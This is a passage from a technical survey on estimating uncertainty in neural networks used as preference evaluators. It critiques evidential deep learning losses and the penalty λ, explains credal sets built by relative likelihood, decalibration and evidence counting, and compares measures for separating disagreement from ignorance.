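Neural networks rarely have counts for individual responses, since most responses have one label or none. A Bayesian neural network instead starts with a prior over its weights and updates it on all the data. Each plausible setting of the weights gives a forecast for U, and together these forecasts form a second-order distribution. Computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for large networks, so developers approximate it, for instance with an ensemble.

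An evidential network outputs a and b, or the parameters of a Dirichlet or normal-inverse-gamma distribution, in a single pass. *probly* (2026) attributes the approach mostly to the compute needed to run or train many networks. However, the network learns to output whatever concentration makes its training loss small, rather than counting votes, so the concentration is right only if the loss favors the right one.

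### Losses that ignore the spread, and losses that remove it

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, sort the losses of sixteen evidential methods into two families. The first family, "inner" losses, averages the second-order distribution into a single forecast and scores that forecast. A Beta(a, b) distribution averages to a/(a + b), so Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both give a forecast of 1/2 and incur the same loss on every vote. The optimum is therefore not unique, and equally good outputs can represent anything from almost no ignorance to a great deal.

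The same problem arises for scores. Averaging a normal-inverse-gamma distribution gives a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, which depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. In the description of U above, ν = 1/2 and β = 2/3 make this quantity 2. Keeping α = 3 but setting ν = 1000 and β = 1.998 also makes it 2. The two networks would predict the same distribution of scores, but the measured ignorance would be 2/3 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

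The second family, "outer" losses, scores each approval rate that the distribution allows and averages the results. These losses favor narrow distributions. Suppose votes split evenly and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each vote. The average loss is 1 for Beta(1, 1), 0.6936 for Beta(500, 500) and 0.6931 for a point mass at one half. The point mass has the lowest average loss whenever the loss is convex, as the logarithmic and squared losses are, because the loss at the mean approval rate is then never higher than the average loss over the individual rates.

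That argument does not depend on the amount of data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, had already proved for coin tosses that the best output under such a loss expresses complete certainty about the coin's bias, regardless of the number of tosses. Jürgens and colleagues extended this result to networks flexible enough to fit any function of their inputs.

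### Adding a penalty

Evidential methods usually add a regularizer, weighted by λ, that penalizes moving away from a flat distribution. The regularizer prevents the distribution from collapsing to a point, but the remaining spread isn't necessarily correct.

To check, Jürgens and colleagues compare the spread with what they call the reference distribution. This is the distribution of forecasts for one input that would result from collecting many fresh datasets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. They don't present it as the true ignorance, and it can't be, since networks that all make the same mistake would show no spread. But if an evidential network's distribution doesn't match it, that distribution fails to capture even how much the forecast depends on which data were sampled.

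Jürgens and colleagues proved that the optimum with a penalty can miss the reference distribution. In their reading, λ sets an "uncertainty budget" for all the training inputs together, and a small enough λ makes the budget too small. This result is weak on its own because it shows only that some values of λ fail. Their simulations are more informative. They generated yes-or-no labels whose true probability rose smoothly from 50 to 90 percent and fell back, and trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 of them. They approximated the reference distribution by drawing 100 datasets.

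The outer loss gave distributions close to a point without a penalty and wider ones with a penalty, but the wider ones were still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing λ across several orders of magnitude did not bring them much closer. Among 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples, those with the unpenalized inner loss gave very different concentrations depending on their random starting weights. Under the unpenalized outer loss, the concentrations were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. In a second simulation, with numerical targets, the networks predicted the mean very well but estimated their own ignorance badly.

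### The formula behind the penalty

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what the penalized loss aims for. Let η be the vector of true label probabilities for a response, and α₀ the parameters of the prior. For a group of widely used outer losses, which they show to be equivalent despite their different motivations, the best output is

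Dir(α₀ + η/λ)

Averaged over the true labels, the loss of a distribution Q is the expected value of −Σ η_k log θ_k under Q, plus λ times the divergence of Q from the prior. The Q that minimizes this loss is proportional to the prior multiplied by exp((1/λ) Σ η_k log θ_k). This exponential is the product of the θ_k, each raised to the power η_k/λ, so multiplying a Dirichlet prior by it adds η_k/λ to each parameter. Every response therefore gets the same Q as if it had received exactly 1/λ votes, divided in the true proportions.

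With a flat prior (1, 1), an even split and λ = 0.01, the target is Dir(1 + 50, 1 + 50) = Dir(51, 51). It is Dir(51, 51) whether the training set holds a thousand examples or a billion. Other values of λ give other targets for the same response:

| λ | Best output for an even split | Middle 95% of approval rates | Ignorance as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.5, 1.5) | 6 to 94% | 25% |
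| 0.1 | Dir(6, 6) | 23 to 77% | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | Dir(51, 51) | 40 to 60% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | Dir(501, 501) | 47 to 53% | 0.1% |

The developer's choice of λ therefore determines the reported ignorance. Even an evaluator with conclusive evidence that people are evenly split would have to report uncertainty about that split, by an amount that depends on λ. The disagreement term is the rest of the variance, so it also depends on λ, although the true disagreement about a response does not. A large λ also distorts the forecast. If 90 percent of people approve of a response and λ = 1, the best output is Dir(1.9, 1.1), whose mean is 63 percent.

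The formula describes an ideal network with unlimited data, so Shen and colleagues also trained real image classifiers on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy on held-out images rose with more data, but the average reported ignorance stayed almost constant.

An earlier simulation by Bengs and colleagues seems to show the opposite. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best second-order distribution fell from 7.4 bits after ten tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 for the flat distribution. The figures fit a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, since 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 8.19 bits. Evidential networks apply the penalty to every training example, so it grows as fast as the data. Bengs and colleagues point this out, and note that the prior's influence therefore never fades, whereas in Bayesian inference it does.

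This difference explains why a quantity set by λ can't measure ignorance. With the logarithmic loss and λ = 1, if the penalty applies once, the best output is the Bayesian posterior (prior plus counts). If the penalty applies to every example, the best output for a coin tossed N times matches that posterior only when λ = 1/N. Bengs and colleagues considered shrinking λ as data accumulate, but objected that the developer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. It also wouldn't work with many responses, because the network has only one λ for all of them. S has a thousand votes and would need λ = 0.001, while U has none and would need an infinite λ.

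Bengs and colleagues also stated theorems about values of λ that are too large or too small. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which treat the entropy of a point mass as zero when it is minus infinity. The claim about small values does not hold, but the claim about large values, that the distribution never narrows to the truth, holds for every λ greater than zero, because the formula above always gives some spread.

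### Could another loss do better?

For ordinary forecasts, a strictly proper scoring rule is a loss that forecasters minimize in expectation only by reporting what they believe. Under the logarithmic loss, for example, a forecaster who believes that approval has a 70 percent chance expects the lowest loss from saying 70 percent. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether any loss does the same for a second-order distribution and concludes that apparently none does.

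Suppose the loss compares the reported distribution with one vote at a time, and that one evaluator believes Beta(1, 1) while another believes Beta(500, 500). Both think the next vote will be an approval with probability one half, so they expect the same loss from any distribution they might report. Therefore, no such loss can make the first evaluator strictly prefer to report Beta(1, 1) and the second strictly prefer to report Beta(500, 500).

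Under certain conditions, the theorems in the paper also rule out losses for which an honest report only ties for best. This claim is too strong for yes-or-no votes. The squared error of the distribution's mean satisfies the first of the conditions, and an honest report ties for best under this loss. But every other report with the same mean ties too, so such a loss gives no reason to be honest about the spread, and the practical conclusion still holds.

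Bengs and colleagues attributed the difficulty to training a second-order distribution, which describes probabilities, on votes alone. They argued that the probabilities can't be observed even in principle, because each response has a single fixed one, and that learning at this level must therefore start from a prior. This is true for a single response. Across a group of responses, however, the true rates vary, and several votes per response carry information about how much they vary. Higher-order calibration uses this information, so the obstacle applies only to training with one label per response.

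### Evidential regression

The best-known evidential method for numerical scores is deep evidential regression, which Alexander Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses the t-distribution loss described above, with its interchangeable ν and β, and adds a penalty of λ(2ν + α) times the absolute prediction error. The penalty discourages confident mistakes, but Meinert and colleagues showed that it doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because β can still compensate for any change in ν. The network can keep its predictions the same and lower the penalty by shrinking ν and β together toward zero. It then reports nearly all of its uncertainty as ignorance and almost none as disagreement, whatever the data are. Bengs and colleagues showed that the loss also fails as a scoring rule, because a network that could output the exact distribution of scores would do better to output a vaguer one.

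Yet the method often gives sensible-looking results, and Meinert and colleagues tried to explain why. They repeated Amini's own test, in which a network learns the curve y = x³ from 1,000 points with noise of standard deviation 3, and trained it 50 times. The estimated ignorance was high outside the range of the data. Inside that range, ν depended mostly on the first few passes of training. Where the network was slow to fit the curve, large errors pushed ν down quickly, and it stayed low. The estimated ignorance there therefore reflected how fast the network had learned each part of the curve. The estimate of the noise peaked at about 0.7, although the true value was 3 everywhere.

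Large errors can also come from noisy data. In another simulation, the noise was ten times greater on one side of a narrow peak than on the other, and the estimated ignorance was also lopsided. An evaluator trained this way could mistake a divisive response for an unfamiliar one, which is the confusion the method was meant to remove. Dividing each error by the predicted width of the distribution before applying the penalty made the ignorance estimate roughly symmetric.

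Meinert and colleagues then tested the method on a larger task, estimating depth from about 27,000 images of indoor scenes. The method's measure of ignorance was nearly the same as the width of its t-distribution, which is normally read as noise. A plain Gaussian network trained for long enough also learned to separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones well by its standard deviation, though this became less accurate as a measure of noise. On this task, at least, the four-parameter distribution seems to have added little to an ordinary mean and variance.

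### Using the scores only to rank

Defenders of evidential networks can accept nearly all of this and reply that many uses don't need an accurate measure of ignorance. Someone deciding which inputs to label next, or which ones are out-of-distribution, only needs to know which score is higher. Jürgens and colleagues think this is why the methods do well on such tasks. Meinert and colleagues give the example of a system that rejects its own decision and falls back on human supervision when its uncertainty is high. The exact value then matters less, and a heuristic that takes little compute can be very useful.

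The evidence for ranking is reasonably good on images. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested whether reported ignorance could pick out images from four other sources. Detection improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. If the networks were measuring ignorance, some value of λ should be right and smaller values should make them overconfident. The steady improvement makes more sense if the network is learning to give large totals to familiar inputs, because a smaller λ raises the target total. Shen and colleagues show that the training scheme is almost the same as that of energy-based models, an existing family of out-of-distribution detectors that are not claimed to separate disagreement from ignorance.

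*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), for example, openly adopts this reading. It infers the relevance of search results from users' clicks, and it accepts the proofs but keeps evidential training as a heuristic. Its loss favors spread-out distributions, and it stops training early so that they don't collapse to points. The amount of spread then depends on when training stops, which is tolerable for ranking but not for a measurement.

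*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) offers more direct evidence in favor. Its classifier, MoDEX, reported less ignorance as its training set of CIFAR-10 images grew, unlike the methods that Shen and colleagues tested. The paper acknowledges that MoDEX shares the general limits of evidential methods and claims only that its scores are useful for comparing inputs. That limited claim seems right, because a good estimate of ignorance must fall on average as data is added, but the fall doesn't show that the estimate is the right size. A developer could produce the same decline by lowering λ for larger datasets.

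How accurate an estimate of ignorance must be depends on how the evaluator uses it. A ranking is enough to send the most unfamiliar tenth of responses to a person, but the magnitude must be right to subtract ignorance from a reward or to estimate how much of the uncertainty about a response more votes could remove. Hoarau reports that researchers in the field generally conclude that evidential learning is unsuitable for properly quantifying ignorance, and the proofs support that conclusion for single-label training.

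### Repairs

The most promising fix is to train the network to match a real distribution. Shen and colleagues trained several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then trained one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their forecasts, a procedure called distillation. The scoring-rule argument doesn't apply because the loss compares the network's distribution with a set of forecasts, not with a single vote. The distilled network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and its own mistakes, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. Shen and colleagues also report that it corrects the flat ignorance estimates. Only the distilled network is needed in use, but developers must still train the others first.

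A distilled network's estimate of its ignorance can't be more informative than the models it copies. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared two reasons why trained networks differ, random variation in training and the choice of data sample, and found that random variation in training contributed more. An ordinary ensemble captured that part well, with a correlation of about 0.95. The paper therefore suggests that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty in predictions more than collecting more data would. But if a developer can average uncertainty away without any new votes, it is hardly ignorance about what people prefer, and a network distilled from an ensemble would still include it in its estimate of ignorance.

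Other proposals change where the training signal comes from. *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (2026) starts from networks that learned to fill in hidden parts of their inputs. Their predictions vary with what is hidden, and the method uses this variation to teach an evidential network how to divide its uncertainty. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the Dirichlet output but derives a new loss from possibility theory, which grades how plausible each hypothesis is without requiring the grades to add up to one. Both address the right problem, the lack of a meaningful target. However, variation from hidden inputs may not track ignorance about human preferences, since a network can be very good at filling in missing text and still predict poorly whether people would like it.

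*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses a different fault. When an evidential network outputs zero evidence for an input, that input gives no training signal, so the network can't learn from the examples that would help it most. For U, the network's output could stay at Beta(1, 1) even after people had voted on the poem. Fixing the fault would let the evidence grow, but the λ in the loss would still determine how much.

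## Credal sets: how they are built and measured

A credal set, unlike a second-order distribution, gives its members no weights. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley laid the groundwork, Levi in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and Walley in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. Following Walley, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, summarize a credal set by two numbers for each event A:

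lower probability of A = the smallest probability that any member of the set gives to A

upper probability of A = the largest probability that any member of the set gives to A

For yes-or-no votes, the set is an interval of approval rates whose ends are the lower and upper probabilities of approval. These are 0.47 and 0.53 for S, the evenly split response, and 0 and 1 for U, the unfamiliar poem. With three or more labels, lower and upper probabilities no longer determine the set, because different sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities for every event.

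### Sets compared with flat distributions

The set for U covers the same approval rates as the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), but the flat distribution definitely predicts that two voters agree two thirds of the time and that ten voters all approve one time in eleven. The set leaves the chance of agreement anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, and the chance of ten approvals anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to prefer sets for representing ignorance, since a distribution always adds assumptions beyond which candidates are plausible.

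Leaving out the weights also loses information. In the unanimous world, people always agree but the evaluator can't tell on what. A second-order distribution can represent this by putting half its weight on 0 and half on 1. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) treats that belief as the greatest ignorance possible when disagreement is ruled out. A credal set is convex, so one that contains 0 and 1 must also contain every rate between them. This makes it identical to the set for U, so it doesn't show that people agree.

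Complete ignorance also prevents ordinary Bayesian learning. Suppose an evaluator admits every prior distribution over the approval rate and updates each one on ten approvals. Some priors are so concentrated around 10 percent that ten votes barely move them, and others are just as concentrated around every other rate, so the forecasts still range from 0 to 100 percent. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, credit this result to Walley and note that no amount of data overcomes it. A method that builds credal sets from data therefore needs some way to discard members.

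### Keeping whatever explains the votes well enough

Relative likelihood provides one. If k of n people approve of a response, the approval rate that makes these votes most probable is k/n. The relative likelihood of any other rate p is the probability of the votes under p, divided by their probability under k/n:

p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) / [(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k)]

The credal set contains every p for which this ratio is at least a chosen threshold α, and computing it requires no prior. With 5 approvals in 10, the ratio simplifies to (4p(1 − p))^5. If α is 0.147, 4p(1 − p) must be at least 0.147^(1/5), or about 0.68, which is true for rates from 22 to 78 percent. With 500 approvals in 1,000, the exponent is 500, so 4p(1 − p) must be at least 0.996, and the set runs from 47 to 53 percent. With no votes, every rate fits the data equally well, so the ratio is always 1 and the set runs from 0 to 100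 percent.

The threshold of 0.147 comes from a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. The theorem implies that with many votes, the relative likelihood of the true rate is at least 0.147 about 95 percent of the time, so the set works as a 95 percent confidence interval. With few votes, this is only approximate. For example, if the true approval rate is 50 percent and ten people vote, the set contains 50 percent only when three to seven of them approve, which happens 89 percent of the time.

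Other thresholds give wider or narrower sets:

| α | Set for 5 approvals in 10 | Set for 500 approvals in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43 to 57% | 49 to 51% |
| 0.5 | 32 to 68% | 48 to 52% |
| 0.147 | 22 to 78% | 47 to 53% |
| 0.01 | 11 to 89% | 45 to 55% |

A high threshold can easily exclude the truth. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, a fair coin lands heads six times in ten, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps only probabilities of heads from about 53 to 67 percent. The developer chooses α, much as the developer of an evidential network chooses λ. But at any fixed α, a hundred times as many votes shrink the set to roughly a tenth of its width, whereas λ fixes the spread regardless of the amount of data.

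### From votes to networks

Most responses in a preference dataset have one vote or none, so developers apply the threshold to whole models. They find the network that gives the training labels the highest probability, and count another network as plausible if it gives them at least α times that probability. The credal set for a response consists of the forecasts of all the plausible networks. Developers cannot list all of these networks, so in practice they use a few to represent the rest.

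Löhr and colleagues argue that an ordinary ensemble is a poor basis for a credal set because its members cluster around the best fit. They first train one network as well as they can. They then train others and stop each at a different likelihood relative to the first, between α and 1, so that some fit distinctly worse than others. To make the networks differ, they initialize each one to put nearly all its probability on a different label. The forecasts therefore span every possibility before training, and the set shrinks as the networks learn. The lowest and highest probabilities forecast for each label become the ends of its interval.

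Coverage and efficiency measure how well such sets perform. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true label distribution lies inside the set. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the intervals. A method that always returned the interval from 0 to 100 percent would have perfect coverage but zero efficiency, so neither measure means much alone.

Löhr and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10H photographs, MRI scans rated for quality by radiologists, and ChaosNLI sentence pairs, each with 100 annotations on whether the first sentence implies the second. By varying α, they could trade efficiency for coverage, and they reached high coverage on all three datasets. Sets of all blends of an ordinary ensemble's members reached only low coverage. Label-by-label intervals from an ordinary ensemble, which allow more distributions, did about as well as the new method on ChaosNLI and nearly as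 well on CIFAR-10H, but they have no setting to adjust. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) used ensembles of 20 networks and also found that lowering the threshold raised coverage.

But the settings that give high coverage are bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Löhr and colleagues tested whether the measured ignorance of networks trained on CIFAR-10 could pick out photographs of house numbers, where a score of 0.5 is again chance. The score was 0.948 at α = 1, 0.739 at α = 0.4 and 0.582 at α = 0.2. They attribute the drop to low thresholds admitting models that fit poorly, which widens the sets for familiar images too. At α = 1 all the networks should fit the training images about equally well but can still disagree about other kinds of images, so their disagreement is a better signal of unfamiliarity. A developer would therefore want a low α for sets that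 contain the truth and a high α for detecting out-of-distribution responses.

### Decalibration

Training many networks is infeasible for the largest models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one trained network. The method adds a constant t to the network's raw score for one label, using the same t on every input. A positive t makes the label more probable, and a negative t makes it less probable. Moving t far enough in either direction reduces the likelihood of the training labels to α times its original value. The two values of t at which this happens give the label's upper and lower probabilities on any new input. The log-likelihood is concave in t, so a simple search finds both limits.

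On CIFAR-10, decalibrated sets did better than the early-stopped ensembles where coverage was high, and about as well where it was moderate. On ChaosNLI, the two methods were similar at high coverage. Decalibration was slightly worse than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images, but it needed no additional training. Because it uses only the network's outputs, Hofman and colleagues could also apply it to CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text. They didn't have CLIP's training data, so they used labeled CIFAR-10 images to find the limits on t. A developer could do the same with someone else's language-model judge and human votes, if the judge's probabilities are available.

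The formula has an awkward consequence for the problem of S and U. If the network originally gives a label probability q, the shifted probability is

q·e^t / (1 − q + q·e^t)

The limits on t are the same for every input, so the interval depends only on q. Suppose a network forecasts 50 percent for each of 1,000 training votes, and the votes split evenly. With α = 0.147, t can range from about −0.12 to 0.12, and S gets an interval of 47 to 53 percent. If the network also forecasts 50 percent for U, then U gets the same interval, although nobody has voted on anything like it. Decalibration shows how firmly the training set as a whole determines the network's tendency to predict a label, but it can't distinguish between two responses with the same forecast. It can still detect many unfamiliar images because classifiers are often less confident about them.

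### Reading disagreement and ignorance off a set

The most common way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty in a set is to take the highest entropy of any member as the total uncertainty, the lowest as disagreement, and the difference as ignorance. For S, the highest entropy is 1 bit and the lowest is 0.997, so nearly all the uncertainty is disagreement. For U, the highest is 1 bit and the lowest is 0, so all of it is ignorance. The flat distribution Beta(1, 1) gave U only 0.28 bits of ignorance.

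González-García and colleagues object that this measure of ignorance is only the remainder of a subtraction and has no clear meaning of its own. A small calculation supports their objection. If the evaluator knows that the approval rate is between 47 and 53 percent, the measure gives 0.003 bits of ignorance. If the rate is between 94 and 100 percent, it gives 0.33 bits. Both intervals are six points wide, but the second value is more than a hundred times as large because entropy changes much faster near certainty than near an even split.

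The size of the set seems a more direct measure. For yes-or-no votes, size is the width of the interval, and Sale and colleagues showed that it has nearly all the properties one would want. With more labels, volume can be zero even when the evaluator is still ignorant. Suppose annotators rate responses as bad, normal or good, and the evaluator knows that exactly 20 percent will choose "normal" but nothing about how the rest will divide. The possible distributions form a line inside a triangle, and a line has no area, so the volume is zero. Volume is also very sensitive to the set's boundary when there are many labels. Shrinking a set by 5 percent in every direction removes 37 percent of its volume with ten labels and more than 99 percent with a hundred.

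An older alternative, the generalized Hartley measure, gives more weight to cases where the set leaves more labels open. For yes-or-no votes, it equals the width of the interval, but computing it requires summing over every subset of the labels, which becomes infeasible when there are many labels.

González-García and colleagues instead measure distances between distributions. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. An evaluator is fully certain if it gives one label probability 1. Disagreement under a single distribution is its distance from the nearest such certainty, which equals the error rate of the best guess at one vote. Members of a credal set can differ in this respect, so disagreement becomes a range. Ignorance is half the largest distance between any two members. The total is the distance from the whole set to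 certainty, which is the worst error rate the evaluator might have if it committed to one guess. For an interval of approval rates from a to b, the formulas are

lowest disagreement = the smaller of a and 1 − b

ignorance = (b − a)/2

total = the smaller of 1 − a and b

The measures give the following results for S, for U, and for a response with 5 approvals in 10:

| Measure | S (47 to 53%) | 5 in 10 (22 to 78%) | U (0 to 100%) |
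|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, lowest entropy | 0.997 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Ignorance, difference of entropies | 0.003 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Ignorance, width of the interval | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Disagreement, distance | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Ignorance, distance | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Total, distance | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1 |

The distance-based definitions don't assume that disagreement and ignorance add up to the total. For yes-or-no votes, the total equals the lowest disagreement plus twice the ignorance, but this isn't necessarily true with more labels. Of the entries in the table, the range for disagreement seems to reflect most accurately what the evaluator knows. The entropy measure gives U zero disagreement, as if the evaluator had found that everyone agrees about the poem. The distance measure gives a range from 0 to 0.50, the full range possible for a yes-or-no vote.

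González-García and colleagues compared the measures on 64 small datasets. They let classifiers reject the items they were most uncertain about, then averaged the accuracy on the remaining items over all rejection rates. On the 59 datasets with at most ten labels, the distance measure of ignorance scored 86.8 percent, the Hartley measure 87.1, and the difference of entropies 79.5. Rejecting items by disagreement scored higher, at 89.2 for both the entropy and distance versions. A measure can score well on this test by finding likely mistakes, whatever their cause, so the results are weak evidence about which measure isolates ignorance.

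### When the set misses the truth

All these measures take the set as given. González-García and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate set distorts any measure computed from it. Their own measures may be especially vulnerable because they depend on the set's most extreme members, so one badly calibrated network can change the result a lot. For an evaluator, a set that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large, because it makes the evaluator appear to know more than it does.

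Relative likelihood doesn't prevent this, because it only compares models with the best one available. Suppose 1,000 responses in the unanimous world have one vote each, and the network can't tell the approved responses from the rejected ones. Its best forecast for each is 50 percent, and with α = 0.147 the set runs from 47 to 53 percent. Every response's true rate is 0 or 100 percent, so the set is always wrong, and more data of the same kind would narrow it. Wilks's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the true model is among the candidates. In the split world, the same votes would produce the same set, and it would be right. Credal sets therefore share second-order distributions' limit on learning from single votes.

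Sets built from ensembles have a related weakness, which is that they can exclude the true probability. The three networks in the earlier example gave U a 27, 50 and 73 percent chance of beating its rival, so their set runs from 27 to 73 percent. If 95 percent of people would prefer U, the true value is outside that range. Members of a reward-model ensemble usually learn from the same votes and often start from the same pretrained language model. If the annotators were unusually fond of long answers, every member would overrate long answers, and adding members wouldn't bring the set closer to what other people prefer.

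Statistical tests can catch some of these failures. If a set always contains the true distribution, then some blend of its members, possibly a different one for each input, must be calibrated. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced a test that looks for a calibrated blend and rejects the set if there is none. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, 2025) introduced a newer version that learns the blend and accounts for variation between inputs. Rejection is evidence against the set, but passing proves little, because an invalid set can also have a calibrated blend. In the unanimous world, a set containing only the forecast of 50 percent would pass because half the votes are approvals, even though 50 percent is not the true rate for any response.

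Measuring coverage directly requires many votes per item, and even then, low measured coverage can partly reflect noise in the votes, especially for narrow sets. The experiments above treat the annotators' vote shares as the true distribution. But if the true approval rate is 50 percent, the share among 100 voters falls between 47 and 53 percent only about half the time. A set from 47 to 53 percent would count as a miss the other half of the time, even though it contains the true rate.

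### Counting the evidence nearby

One reply is to make the size of each set depend on how much evidence there is about that particular input. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, compare a new input with the training inputs in the network's internal representation. Each training label counts as a fraction of a vote, close to 1 if its input is very similar to the new one and close to 0 if it is very different. Let e be the sum of these fractions and p̂ the resulting vote shares. The set then contains every distribution p for which

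KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. As e falls toward zero, the limit grows without bound, and the set expands to include everything.

This method applies the earlier vote calculation to a network. A response with evidence equivalent to 1,000 evenly split votes gets a set from 47 to 53 percent, one with evidence equivalent to ten gets 22 to 78 percent, and one unlike anything in the data gets 0 to 100 percent. The method can therefore distinguish S from U even when the network forecasts 50 percent for both, which decalibration can't do. The method also needs only one trained network.

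The method's success depends on how the network measures similarity. If the network represents the poem much as it represents English prose, votes on English prose will count as evidence about the poem, and the set will be too narrow. The method also treats votes on similar responses as repeated votes on one response. In the unanimous world, a thousand similar responses with one vote each would still produce a set from 47 to 53 percent.

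Hofman and colleagues also mention conformal prediction, which uses held-out items to adjust the size of sets until the sets contain the truth at a chosen rate. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, but only on average over items from the same source as the held-out ones. To apply it to approval rates, developers also need held-out items with enough votes to estimate those rates.

### Learning from imprecise annotations

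The methods described so far build credal sets from models trained on ordinary labels. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, instead attach a credal set to each training item. They argue that turning annotations into one exact target discards information about which other targets the annotations would support, and that training an ensemble on the exact targets can't recover it.

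One way to build a credal set is to use the share of annotators who chose the most popular label as that label's minimum probability. If 70 percent of annotators rate a response as good, 20 percent as normal and 10 percent as bad, the set contains every distribution that gives "good" at least 70 percent. The other 30 percent can be divided among the three labels in any way. A single network with two outputs is then trained on the set. The pessimistic output learns from whichever distribution gives it the highest loss, and the optimistic output from whichever gives it the lowest. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the pessimistic target assigns the free 30 percent to the label with the lowest probability in the pessimistic output, and the optimistic target assigns it to the label with the highest probability in the optimistic output. The distance between the two outputs measures ignorance,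 and their average is the forecast.

Wang and Chau proved a bound on the expected loss of the averaged forecast. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the average width of the label sets and is zero when the labels are exact. The proof assumes that every label set contains the true label distribution, and they acknowledge that sets built from few annotations may not. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the set between the two outputs contains the true distribution.

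They trained their network on the human annotations in CIFAR-10H and tested it on other CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 87.0 percent, the same as an ensemble of five networks, while decalibration reached 84.3 percent. When the methods rejected the images they were most uncertain about, average accuracy on the rest was 97.1 percent for the new network, 96.9 for the ensemble and 94.9 for decalibration. The new network matched the ensemble with less computation, but a method can score well here by detecting errors, so these results don't show that the gap between the outputs measures ignorance.

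There is reason to doubt that it does, because the width of each label set equals the share of annotators who rejected the most popular label, which measures disagreement. Seven approvals in ten and 700 in 1,000 both give a set from 70 to 100 percent, although the evaluator knows far more in the second case. A single approval gives exactly 100 percent, with no uncertainty. For S, the set would run from 50 to 100 percent or from 0 to 50 percent, depending on how the method breaks the tie.

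This fault comes from how the label sets are built, and the training method could use others. Relative likelihood with α = 0.147 would give intervals of 15 to 100 percent for a single approval, 39 to 92 percent for seven approvals in ten votes, and 67 to 73 percent for 700 in 1,000. Training would be no harder, since the highest and lowest losses over an interval occur at its ends. The label sets would then reflect how little can be learned about a response from a few votes. They would still provide no information about responses like U, which have no votes, and training would not force the two outputs to differ on those responses. Wang and Chau therefore present their measure as a complement to the uncertainty that comes from fitting a model to limited data.

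## How the standard split fails when the true uncertainty is known

For a real response, there is no known true value of an evaluator's ignorance to check an estimate against. In a simulation, the researcher writes the process that generates the data, and so knows the true average score and noise level for every input. The noise represents disagreement, since it remains however much a model learns. Any other gap between the model's prediction and the truth is ignorance. Jürgens and colleagues used simulations like this to test evidential networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) compared eight methods of several kinds in *Position* and argued that methods for estimating ignorance are "fundamentally incomplete".

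### A curve with a hard half and an easy half

In the main simulation, networks learn a curve from noisy points:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve swings up and down more than seven times, with almost no noise. Further right, the curve is smooth but the noise is large. In a correct split, the uncertainty would be mostly ignorance on the left and mostly noise on the right.

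To measure the true ignorance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each, with different random starting weights. The 200 networks separate three components:

ignorance = squared bias + variance from the choice of data + variance from training

Bias is the gap between the networks' average prediction and the true curve. Variance comes from the choice of data if that average shifts from one dataset to the next, and from training if networks with the same dataset still differ. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021) had already divided the variance this way.

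An ordinary ensemble of ten networks got the left half backwards. Its members missed the swings in much the same way, so the ensemble reported little ignorance and a lot of noise. The usual training loss explains why. A network that predicts a mean m and a variance v minimizes the average of (y − m)²/(2v) + (log v)/2. For any given m, the best v is the average squared error. Where the true mean is f and the true noise variance is σ², that is

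v = σ² + (f − m)²

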